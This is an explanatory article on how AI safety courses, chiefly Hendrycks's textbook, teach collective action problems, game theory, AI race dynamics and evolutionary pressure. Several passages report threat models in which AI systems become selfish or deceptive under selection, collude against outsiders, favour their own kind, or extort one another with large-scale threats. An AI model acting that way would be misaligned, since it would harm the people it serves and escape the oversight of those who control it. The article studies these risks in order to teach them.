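# Collective action problems and evolutionary pressure in the teaching of AI safety

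## What a collective action problem is, and why AI safety courses teach it

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than they could have been. Social scientists use the idea to explain arms races, overfishing and the slow response to climate change. Teachers of AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, use it to argue that making each AI system reliable does not ensure overall safety, because outcomes also depend on how developers, states and AI agents (systems that act with some independence) deal with one another.

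The fullest teaching text is a chapter by Dan Hendrycks in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a textbook for university students. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. An earlier chapter covers single-agent safety, the work of making one AI system reliable and aligned with what people want from it, considered separately from other systems and actors. In the chapter on collective action, Hendrycks argues that considerable risk would remain even if that work succeeded and every AI agent were loyal and every human operator meant well. Single-agent safety is still necessary, because an unreliable system is dangerous even on its own.

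One of his opening examples is the Rockefeller forest of Northern California, where the trees, by his figure, average more than 350 feet tall. Growing tall uses resources and makes a tree more likely to break, and its only benefit is to keep the tree out of its neighbours' shade. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light while using far fewer resources. But a single short tree among tall ones would get very little light, and trees have no way to agree on a height limit.

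The same problem arises when people work longer hours than they would like because their rivals for promotion do, and when states arm because their neighbours arm. The parties compete for something scarce, and their success depends on their standing relative to each other. Each can improve its standing by giving up something else it values, so all of them give it up and their relative standing stays the same. In the AI version of the story, companies and states give up caution.

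### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this pattern precisely. An agent is anything that chooses: a person, a company, a state, a program. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. Game theorists usually assume that agents are rational and self-interested, meaning only that each acts as if trying to get the highest payoff for itself.

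The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to understand.

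In Hendrycks's version, the police have caught Alice and Bob breaking into a house. The police can prove trespass but need a confession to prove that the pair planned a burglary. They hold the two in separate cells and offer each the same deal. The middle column of the table gives the sentences, and the last column is for a variant discussed below.

| Choices | Years in prison (Alice, Bob) | Years, with a three-year penalty for confessing |
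|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice silent, Bob confesses | 8, 0 | 8, 3 |
| Alice confesses, Bob silent | 0, 8 | 3, 8 |
| Both confess | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

If Bob stays silent, Alice serves one year if she also stays silent and none if she confesses. If Bob confesses, she serves eight years if she stays silent and three if she confesses. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for her whatever the other player does. Bob faces the same possible sentences, so both confess and serve three years each.

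That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Alice alone switched to silence, her sentence would rise from three years to eight. The outcome is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. Mutual silence would save each of them two years.

The separate cells contribute little to the dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for confessing requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so Alice does not need to predict what Bob will do. If the two had sworn silence beforehand, each would still do better by breaking the oath, unless somebody could enforce it. More intelligence would not help either. The lesson Hendrycks draws for AI is that very capable agents who reason correctly can still end up with an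 outcome that all of them dislike.

Philosophers dispute one possible exception, which is relevant to software because software can be copied. If Bob were an exact replica of Alice, the two would choose alike, so either both would stay silent or both would confess. Some conclude that Alice should then stay silent. Others reply that her choice doesn't cause his, so confessing still shortens her sentence whatever he does.

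Hendrycks gives the example of two shopkeepers in a Prisoner's Dilemma who undercut each other until both earn less, though their customers presumably benefit. He notes that the model leaves out the customers, just as the prison story leaves out the police. "Inefficient" therefore means inefficient for the players, and anyone who says that competition between AI companies harms the public has to show it separately. Competition law starts from customers' interests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing safety jointly and sharing information, even where this would clearly do good.

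### Changing the payoffs

The dilemma depends on the size of the penalties, which people can sometimes change. Criminal gangs do this by punishing informers. Hendrycks models the punishment by adding the equivalent of three years in prison for anyone who confesses, and the last column of the table shows the result.

If Bob stays silent, Alice now does better by staying silent too, since she serves one year instead of three. If Bob confesses, she does better by confessing, since she serves six years instead of eight. She therefore no longer has a dominant strategy. Mutual silence has become a Nash equilibrium, and mutual confession is still one. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

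The new game also clears up a common confusion about equilibrium, one that Hendrycks shares at one point. He explains the equilibrium of the original game by saying that neither prisoner would want to change even if the other did. That is true in the original game because confession is dominant, but an equilibrium requires only that neither prisoner would gain by changing alone. In the Stag Hunt, two prisoners who both confess are in equilibrium, yet each would switch to silence if the other did.

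With these numbers, a penalty of less than one year leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma in place. A penalty between one and five years turns the game into a Stag Hunt, and above five years silence is dominant and the problem disappears. In the middle range, with a penalty of *f* years, staying silent minimises Alice's expected sentence only if she thinks the chance of Bob staying silent is above (5 − *f*)/4. That threshold is 75 percent at two years, 50 percent at the three years Hendrycks uses, and 25 percent at four. A weak penalty can therefore make mutual silence stable without leading the prisoners to choose it.

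Hendrycks's other remedy is to make the agents more altruistic. He reasons that agents who cared about each other's payoffs as much as their own would converge on mutual silence, because it has the lowest total sentence. His own figures don't quite support this. The total is two years if both stay silent, eight if only one does, and six if both confess. If Bob is going to confess, an Alice who cares equally about both of them should confess too, because her silence would raise the total from six years to eight. Mutual confession is therefore still an equilibrium. The altruists still need some trust to stay silent, though less than the gang members do. Silence is the better choice for each of them if the other has a more than one in four chance of staying silent.

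In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", since any company that slowed alone would risk losing to its competitors.

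But that risk exists in the Stag Hunt too. The difference is that a company that knew its rivals had slowed would race ahead in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but would slow down too in a Stag Hunt. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, said it expects it would slow down or pause if the others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, this is a Stag Hunt preference. If the other companies share it, a trustworthy way of checking on one another could be enough to get them all to slow down, but if they don't, somebody also has to penalize racing.

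Public statements can't settle the matter, because a company that meant to race would also benefit from making them. Still, the Stag Hunt seems the more useful starting point. Critics of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, object that mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who hopes to solve the problem must have a different game in mind.

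### From choice to selection

Game theory assumes players that act as if they calculate, whereas natural selection needs only things that vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates (conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin). Whatever helps a variant spread then becomes common, even if nobody chose it and everyone would be better off without it. This is how forests come to be full of very tall trees. Hendrycks's chapter ends with evolution because he thinks the same process can act on companies and AI systems, and can favour those that sacrifice the most to stay ahead.

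### Multi-human and multi-AI dynamics

Hendrycks divides the resulting risks into two sets, though he says he does so "crudely". One set comes from multi-human dynamics, the interactions among the people and organisations that build and adopt AI, especially companies and states. Here he worries most that competition will push them to hand more and more power to AI systems, until humanity becomes a "second-class species". He also concludes that convincing competitors in an AI race that they are running a grave risk may not slow them, because they may accept the risk to stay in the race.

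Multi-AI dynamics are interactions with and among AI systems. Selection might favour selfish systems. Systems might cooperate in ways that hurt outsiders, for instance by favouring their own kind. They might also fight, or extort one another with threats on a very large scale.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own principal, the person it acts for, will not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge, because a faithful agent also takes on its principal's disputes. They sort failures by the agents' goals. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal still get in each other's way. In collusion, agents cooperate where the rest of us would prefer competition, as when sellers fix prices.

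Miscoordination can happen without selfishness, as Hammond and colleagues showed in an experiment. They trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then put the two on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small, the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, and the researchers picked conventions that were bound to clash, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate failures in real traffic. But the experiment does show that models can fail together even when each follows a convention that works on its own roads. The researchers expect this kind of trouble to fade as systems get better at communicating, but they are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which greater capability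 may make worse.

Some papers also prove that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately minimal proof. Suppose a forbidden capability requires two others at once, and one agent has the first while another has the second. Neither agent can reach the forbidden capability alone, but they can reach it together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that send each other messages, and adds that a group of agents, taken as a whole, is just a bigger agent. Mathematically, it may be fair to treat multi-agent safety as single-agent safety on a larger scale, but in practice the bigger agent often has no single developer, and its parts may belong to companies that don't trust each other.

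Neither proof shows how often such combinations arise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends looking for them before deployment by putting all the agents in a controlled environment, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds. This is because the failures often take time to build up, and a question-and-answer test will generally miss them.

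## How the material entered AI safety teaching

The textbook chapter traces back to a research agenda for machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) grouped the problems they wanted their field to work on under four headings. The first three were robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (spotting hazards) and alignment (getting systems to pursue human values). They called the fourth "external safety" and later renamed it "systemic safety".

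The fourth heading was about using ML to make the surroundings of AI systems safer, although its name suggests competition between developers. The researchers proposed two projects. One was cyberdefence, because AI systems run alongside ordinary software that attackers can break into. The other was a set of tools for political and military leaders that would forecast events and point out considerations they might miss. The researchers mentioned cooperation in only one sentence, saying that using ML to promote it might become a research area.

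The 2021 paper's case for its second project comes closest to the later teaching. The paper notes that nuclear weapons are a reliable technology, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence made them very dangerous during the Cold War. Hendrycks's chapter on collective action also begins with the point that a reliable technology can still be unsafe. But the paper's remedy was better information. That helps leaders who have misjudged their situation but does little for players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who may understand theirs fully.

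The paper's introduction does mention competition, as a reason to do safety research. Its example is Boeing, which pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The paper doesn't model this competition, but it suggests that more safety research would make safe systems cheaper to build, so companies would feel less pressure to take shortcuts. This would change the payoffs, but it would end a Prisoner's Dilemma only if safety became so cheap that skipping it was no longer profitable.

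The 2021 paper's choice of topics may partly reflect its readership. In a follow-up post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). The post treats competition as an obstacle to particular safety techniques. For example, it discusses training AI systems to avoid gaining more power than they need, and one criticism it lists is that no military would want such a system without international coordination. The 2021 paper is therefore weak evidence of how much Hendrycks worried about competition at the time.

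In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that competition among future beings, including artificial ones, could eliminate much of what people value, and that only global coordination could reliably prevent this. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the worry more general in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which describes many kinds of competition that work like the one among the trees of the Rockefeller forest. In August 2021, a month before *Unsolved Problems*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum published a primer that applied the social science of collective action to AI. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, they distinguish cases where individual and collective interests diverge, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from cases where they converge, as when everyone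 would gain from a common technical platform. They also note that an AI race is not necessarily dangerous and might bring useful systems sooner, but that it becomes dangerous if each developer's interest in speed conflicts with the shared interest in safety. The primer is much closer in subject to the later textbook chapter than the systemic safety agenda is.

### The course and its slides

Hendrycks next designed Introduction to ML Safety, a course for students who already knew deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* (2022) described it as "still very much in beta" and said it would change based on feedback from a summer programme. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* announced an eight-week online run with required homework and coding tasks, scheduled for 20 February to 21 April 2023.

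The course *Schedule* has 23 numbered lectures and keeps the four headings of the 2021 paper. Lecture 18, "Cooperative AI", comes under systemic safety and expands the earlier single sentence on cooperation into a lecture on game theory, covering Nash equilibria, dominant strategies, the Stag Hunt and the harm that collusion does to outsiders. Lecture 22, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", is near the end, in an additional section on existential risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* outline lists this topic under a milder name, "Selection Pressures".

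The slides for that lecture already contain both halves of the later chapter. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks claims that natural selection will come to decide which AI systems are most influential and that it will favour selfish ones, which spread at others' expense whether or not they intend to. A later slide, on groups, describes a well-known model of segregation in which people move house unless more than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. The city becomes segregated even though nobody in the model wants that. Hendrycks concludes that aligned agents do not necessarily produce aligned outcomes, and the next slide introduces collective action problems by name.

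Near the end of the deck, a table contrasts two ways of thinking about dangerous AI. In the first, which Hendrycks calls the training objective view, the danger is a single fanatical optimiser with the wrong goal. Any misalignment leads to doom, and safety requires one airtight solution. In his evolutionary view, there are many agents, and the dangerous ones resemble an invasive species. Some misalignment is inevitable, and the task is to keep competition from leading to a bad outcome for both people and AIs. The first column is something of a caricature, since not everyone who works on single systems believes every flaw is fatal. But the table is the clearest record that Hendrycks wanted to change the picture of where the danger comes from, as well as add a topic.

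The slides are undated. The schedule lists an application deadline of 29 January and material for another lecture due in early 2023, so the lecture very probably came before the paper of the same name, which appeared that March. Hendrycks may have revised the slides later.

### The paper and the overview of 2023

Hendrycks wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) for a general audience, which he notes was unusual for him. He added two fictional stories. In the optimistic one, a well-meaning laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the market, so its researchers' good intentions shape nearly every system. In the other, many companies use many different AIs, and competition leads the companies to hand over more and more decisions to them. He also added a comparison of the fitness of humans and AIs, and a section on regulation. The contrast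 between the two views of danger no longer has its own heading.

Hendrycks also became more cautious. The slides claim that advanced AIs "will be selfish" and that he has shown that the conditions for natural selection hold. The paper's abstract says that the most successful AI agents "will likely have undesirable traits". The later wording is easier to defend, because selection can operate among AI systems without being strong enough to override what their developers want.

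Later that year Hendrycks and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AIs. The AI race section covers military competition, then competition between companies, and then evolution as a more general description of both. The two lines of thought connect here because states and companies face a collective action problem, and how they respond to it determines which AI systems spread.

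The overview is much more concrete than the paper. It includes the Ford Pinto, which Ford sold with a dangerous fuel tank after deciding that an $11 repair per car was too expensive. It also describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded with safety in mind, turned to commercial work to pay for their research. These cases show that competition can push organisations away from caution. They can't show how often it does, since the overview includes the disasters because they were disasters. They are also not direct evidence of whether AI systems themselves become selfish.

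The versions also differ in how they treat the main objection to the argument, that evolution has produced much cooperation. The table compares the reasons for cooperation each version discusses and the remedies it proposes.

| Version | Reasons why AIs might cooperate with people | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture slides | Returned favours, reputation, kinship, group success, trade, social conformity, morality | Better objectives; institutions, including a group of agents that restrains selfish ones |
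| Paper, March 2023 | The same list, without headings for trade and social conformity | Better objectives, constraints and inspection inside the AI, institutions, regulation |
| Overview, 2023 | Returned favours, as the one example discussed | Regulation, human oversight, cyberdefence, international coordination |
| Printed textbook, 2025 | A separate section on cooperation | A separate chapter on governance |

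In all three earlier versions, Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people. But the overview dismisses only one mechanism, so someone who read nothing else could easily think the objection weaker than it is. The remedies also shifted from the design of AI systems towards law and diplomacy, which suits an overview for the public.

### The textbook

The textbook appeared online first, and its website gives 2024 as the year to cite. CRC Press published the print edition in 2025. The 2023 overview became the opening chapter, which covers evolutionary pressures informally in about five pages. The chapter on collective action problems covers them again at greater length and with more theory.

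Going by the table of contents, Hendrycks's later chapter has 34 pages on game theory, 15 on conflict, 14 on cooperation and 13 on evolution. The conflict material, which uses bargaining theory to explain why rational parties fight, has no counterpart in the slides or in the headings of the March 2023 paper. Cooperation had been a set of objections inside the evolutionary argument, but students now learn it as a subject before they reach that argument. The evolution section is called "Evolutionary Pressures" and drops the earlier title about natural selection favouring AIs over humans.

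The online version of the section, *evolutionary pressures*, still makes a strong claim. It tells students to expect "selfish" AI systems by default, optimised for their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing. One of its review questions, which come with model answers, asks why AI development could be subject to evolutionary pressures. A student can answer correctly without having to consider how strong those pressures are compared with a developer's deliberate choices.

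Hendrycks also keeps some material online that isn't in the printed book, including appendices on evolutionary game theory, "other cooperation mechanisms" and the causes of conflict within a system. Judging by their titles, the last two cover topics that the slides had included in the main lecture.

The publisher's page counts for Hendrycks's book roughly show how far the emphasis had moved. "Collective Action Problems" is the longest chapter, at 84 pages, followed by "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics" at 79. "Single-Agent Safety" has 61 pages, and its main sections, on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, cover the whole 2021 agenda. Systemic safety takes up about two pages of that chapter, an odd placement because the topic by definition concerns what lies outside the single system.

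The book differs even more from the course. Robustness, monitoring and alignment filled ten of the 23 lectures (43 percent), but the chapter that now contains them makes up 12 percent of the book. Cooperation and natural selection had two lectures (9 percent), and the chapter on collective action makes up 17 percent of the book. Some of this difference reflects a change in readers. The course was for people who could already build neural networks, while the book is for students from any background, who need less detail on testing networks and have to learn game theory from the beginning. The book's "Safety" part also includes chapters on safety engineering and complex systems, and at 166 pages it is about twice as long as the chapter on collective action. The page counts are therefore good evidence that competition had become a central topic, but much weaker evidence that Hendrycks now thought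 it more important than making individual systems safe.

### Why it comes under "Ethics and Society"

The chapter is in the third part of the book, "Ethics and Society", rather than in "Safety". In the introduction, Hendrycks describes "Safety" as covering how to make individual AI systems safer. The third part covers what people should direct safe systems to do and how the many parties with competing interests can coordinate. By that division, a chapter about several developers, states or AIs belongs in the third part, between the chapters on values and governance.

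This works well for arms races between states but less well for the evolutionary argument, which is partly about what AI systems themselves will be like. If competition selects for deceptive systems, an engineer trying to build an honest one has a safety problem in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks tells readers that the book is "somewhat modular" and that they can choose which chapters to read, so an engineer who stops after "Safety" will see the short version of this argument in the opening chapter but miss the longer treatment.

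He teaches so much general theory because he thinks most people already approach AI risk with models they have never spelled out. He wants to replace these with "explicit, time-tested models" from economics, biology, engineering and other fields. He chose frameworks general enough to apply to individual people, companies, states and AI systems, and he hopes they will help readers adapt as the risks change. The chapter partly addresses de Neufville and Baum's 2021 complaint that writing on AI and collective action was poorly grounded in the wider social science.

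General frameworks such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which still works as it did in 1950, are a practical choice for teaching because they don't date quickly. A textbook built around the chatbots of 2024 would have been out of date within a year or two. But the evidence for these frameworks comes from people, firms, states and living things. Students still need separate evidence that AI systems, which developers can inspect, retrain and withdraw, will behave in the same way.

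## Repeated games, extortion and free riding

Alice and Bob face their dilemma only once, whereas companies and states deal with the same rivals for years. Game theorists study such relationships with the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players face the same dilemma repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting.

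Four letters stand for the payoffs in a round. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. With the prison sentences that Hendrycks uses, T = 0, R = −1, P = −3 and S = −8.

Suppose that after each round there is a chance *w* of another one. Suppose also that Bob plays grudger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. If Alice defects now, she saves one year in this round (T − R). In every later round she serves three years instead of one, a loss of two (R − P). The average number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperating is at least as good for her as long as

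(R − P) × *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ T − R, which is the same as *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these prison sentences the threshold is 1/3, so even a modest chance of meeting again can make cooperation rational if the other player would never cooperate again after a defection.

When a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is likely enough to continue, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection. If Bob will defect in every round whatever Alice does, she does best to defect in every round too. The game is therefore much like the Stag Hunt, where the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other.

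Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. In the last of six rounds, neither player can be punished for defecting, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can predict this, so neither gains by cooperating in the fifth round, and the same reasoning (backward induction) applies to every earlier round. Hendrycks concludes that AI agents may cooperate if they are sufficiently uncertain about whether their dealings are about to end. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because with these payoffs an agent that sees a 10 percent chance of another round should still defect.

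### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated game against one another. His first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. The second had 63 strategies, and this time the entrants didn't know how long the matches would be. Axelrod had drawn five lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds. Both tournaments used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

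Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects on a cooperating partner only after the partner has done the same to it. It won because Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score over all matches. Aggressive programs beat their partners but did badly against one another, while tit-for-tat earned close to 3 points a round with every cooperative partner.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry won about 31 percent, so with slightly different luck in 1980 it might have become the famous one. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it also tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random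 or hostile.

Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. The programs that had finished in the top fifteen cooperated in 80 to 95 percent of rounds in the new runs. Several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when play included random errors. The tournaments are good evidence that returning like for like works among partners who mostly cooperate, but they don't show that it works best everywhere.

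### How a strategy spreads

A small example shows how much the mix of partners matters. Suppose everyone in a large population plays either tit-for-tat or always-defect, and players meet at random for matches of six rounds, the length Hendrycks uses in his illustration. The totals below are for the player named on the left, using the prison sentences Hendrycks assigns in the game.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
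|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −6 | −23 |
| Always-defect | −15 | −18 |

If a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat, its players average −23 + 17*x* and the defectors average −18 + 3*x*. Tit-for-tat does better only when *x* is above 5/14, or about 36 percent. This threshold falls as matches get longer. For matches of *n* rounds it is 5/(2*n* + 2), so at 100 rounds tit-for-tat needs only about 2.5 percent of the population.

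Now suppose strategies with higher payoffs win more followers. The usual model of this is replicator dynamics, in which the growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In the six-round example, the share of tit-for-tat changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(14*x* − 5). Tit-for-tat dies out if it starts at 30 percent of the population and takes over if it starts at 40 percent.

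The last-round problem can return in the same way. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a variant that defects only in the sixth round serves five years instead of six, so it spreads. Once it is common, a variant that defects from the fifth round onwards does better still.

*Evolutionary Game Theory*, an appendix on the AI Safety Book's website, covers models of this kind. The mathematics applies only if successful strategies are actually copied, which has to be shown separately for companies and for AIs.

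### Extortion

Tit-for-tat offers its partner equal terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can also enforce unequal ones. They measured each player's gain from P, the payoff for mutual defection. An extortioner can make sure that its own gain is a fixed multiple of its partner's, whatever the partner does:

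extortioner's score − P = χ × (partner's score − P), where χ is greater than 1.

Hendrycks's example is Extort-2, for which χ is 2. With the payoffs Axelrod used, it cooperates with probability 8/9 after a round in which both players cooperated. The probability falls to 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated and to 1/3 if only the partner did. After mutual defection, it always defects. Against a partner who always cooperates, Extort-2 ends up defecting in a quarter of the rounds. It averages 3.5 points a round and the partner averages 2.25, whereas both would average 3 if they always cooperated. The partner can't do better than 2.25, because any other strategy would lower both scores or leave them unchanged.

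How a victim responds depends on what it understands. Press and Dyson simulated victims that made small changes to their strategy whenever doing so raised their score. All of them ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner the most it could get. A victim who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, and hold out for better terms. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped monitoring the game.

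Whether the simulated victims give in also depends on the payoffs. With Hendrycks's prison sentences, the pair serve eight years in total if only one player confesses, compared with six if both do. By Press and Dyson's formula, a victim that starts out always defecting would then do worse by taking a first small step towards cooperation, so it would keep defecting.

Extortion does much worse in a large population whose members copy successful strategies. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often, and neither gains anything from those meetings. In the simulations in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012), extortioners were never the most common type, and they persisted only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, they helped to displace players who always defect, then were replaced by win-stay, lose-shift,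 a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) also found that these strategies don't last. Extortioners could do better if they recognised one another and extorted only outsiders, but Adami and Hintze expected opponents to evolve ways to evade this recognition. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that evolution favours related generous strategies, in which a player takes the larger share of the loss when cooperation falls short.

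Two findings, however, suggest that extortion can succeed. Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, in which extortioners never play each other. The population that adapted more slowly came to extort the other, and with the parameters they used it took more than 90 percent of the gains. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports an experiment in which people played against computer programs. Most participants gradually gave in to extortion. The extortionate programs scored significantly more than the generous ones, and half of the extortionate programs scored more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

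These results give Hendrycks's warning about AI extortion only partial support. He writes that extortion strategies rarely win tournaments but seldom die out. He expects them to succeed in small groups, where social dynamics resemble natural selection, and after major changes in the environment. The evidence on small groups fits his worry about a future with only a few powerful AI agents. But his point about natural selection needs qualifying, because selection within one large population defeats extortioners. The model answer in AI Safety Book's *Game Theory*, on the textbook's website, describes extortion strategies to students as "often successful" in the repeated game, which is less careful than the chapter.

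In the two-population model, an extortioner profits by refusing to adapt, so fast learning would be a disadvantage. The stable goals and long lifespans that Hendrycks expects some AIs to have would help it more, which makes those traits a greater concern in this model.

Most of Hendrycks's warning, however, is that AIs could threaten enormous deliberate harm, such as simulating conscious minds and torturing them, whereas an extortioner in the Prisoner's Dilemma can threaten nothing worse than defection. He fears that AIs with impartial moral values would be especially vulnerable to such threats. The mathematics shows that an agent which looks only at its own score can be easy to exploit, but not how often AIs would make terrible threats or carry them out. On that question, Hendrycks relies partly on human cases such as ransomware and hostage-taking, and he concedes that the probability of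 AI extortion may be low.

### Free riding in larger groups

In a two-player game, a player can respond directly to a partner who defects, but in a group it is harder to single anyone out. Hendrycks describes collective action problems as Prisoner's Dilemmas with many players, in which each member either contributes to a common good or free rides on the others. His examples include group projects, public health measures in a pandemic, and voting. In his table, *b* is the benefit each member gets when everyone else contributes, and *c* is the cost of contributing.

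| Your choice | Everyone else contributes | Some others contribute | Nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | *b* − *c* | less than *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Free ride | *b* | less than *b* | 0 |

Free riding saves you *c* whatever the others do, so it is your dominant strategy. But if *b* is greater than *c*, everyone does better when all contribute than when nobody does.

The table omits any effect of your own contribution on the benefit. You get *b* when everyone else contributes, whether or not you do, and a lone contributor gets nothing back. Hendrycks says in the text that he means small contributions, but whether a contribution is small depends largely on the size of the group, which the table also omits.

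In the standard public-goods game, each of *n* members can pay into a fund, and the organiser multiplies the total by *r* and divides it equally among all the members, including those who paid nothing. Each dollar you put in returns *r*/*n* dollars to you. If *r* is 3, you get back $1.50 in a group of two, 30 cents in a group of ten, and 3 cents in a group of a hundred. In the group of two, even an entirely selfish member gains by contributing. There is a dilemma only when *r* is greater than 1 and less than *n*.

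So Hendrycks's table is a good approximation for groups of a hundred but a poor one for groups of two or three. This matters for AI because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and one company's caution might noticeably reduce the danger it faces.

Some goods also require a minimum number of contributors. If it takes eight families to build a flood wall and seven have turned up, the eighth gains *b* − *c* by joining. Free riding is then no longer dominant, because each family's best choice depends on how many others it expects to come.

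Repetition can in principle sustain contributions even in a very large group. Suppose that everyone permanently stops contributing after the first free ride. Putting the table's payoffs into the earlier formula then gives a threshold of *w* ≥ *c*/*b*, which does not depend on group size. But a single mistake triggers the punishment, which falls on every member, including those who did nothing wrong. If each member has a 1 percent chance of accidentally failing to contribute in a given round, at least one will fail in about 10 percent of rounds in a group of ten and about 63 percent in a group of a hundred.

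More forgiving strategies do poorly in large groups too. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) extended the work on extortion and generosity to games with many players. Generous strategies did well when a large population played in small groups, but almost disappeared when the groups had ten members.

Real groups usually have ways to punish free riders without giving up the common good. Hendrycks distinguishes mutual coercion, through social norms and reputation, from external coercion, through laws and regulations. During COVID-19, for example, people who ignored health measures risked their neighbours' disapproval, and some venues required proof of vaccination. Both kinds of coercion make defection less attractive, as the gang's penalty for informers does.

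### Shared resources

Fisheries, forests and pastures raise a related problem, because what one person takes is no longer there for others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin called it "the tragedy of the commons". A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the profit from the cow but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herders, so each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

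Hendrycks teaches much the same lesson. He argues that rational users can destroy a resource, such as a rainforest, even when they foresee the loss. He adds that putting AIs in charge would probably not help, since they would inherit the incentives of the people they represent.

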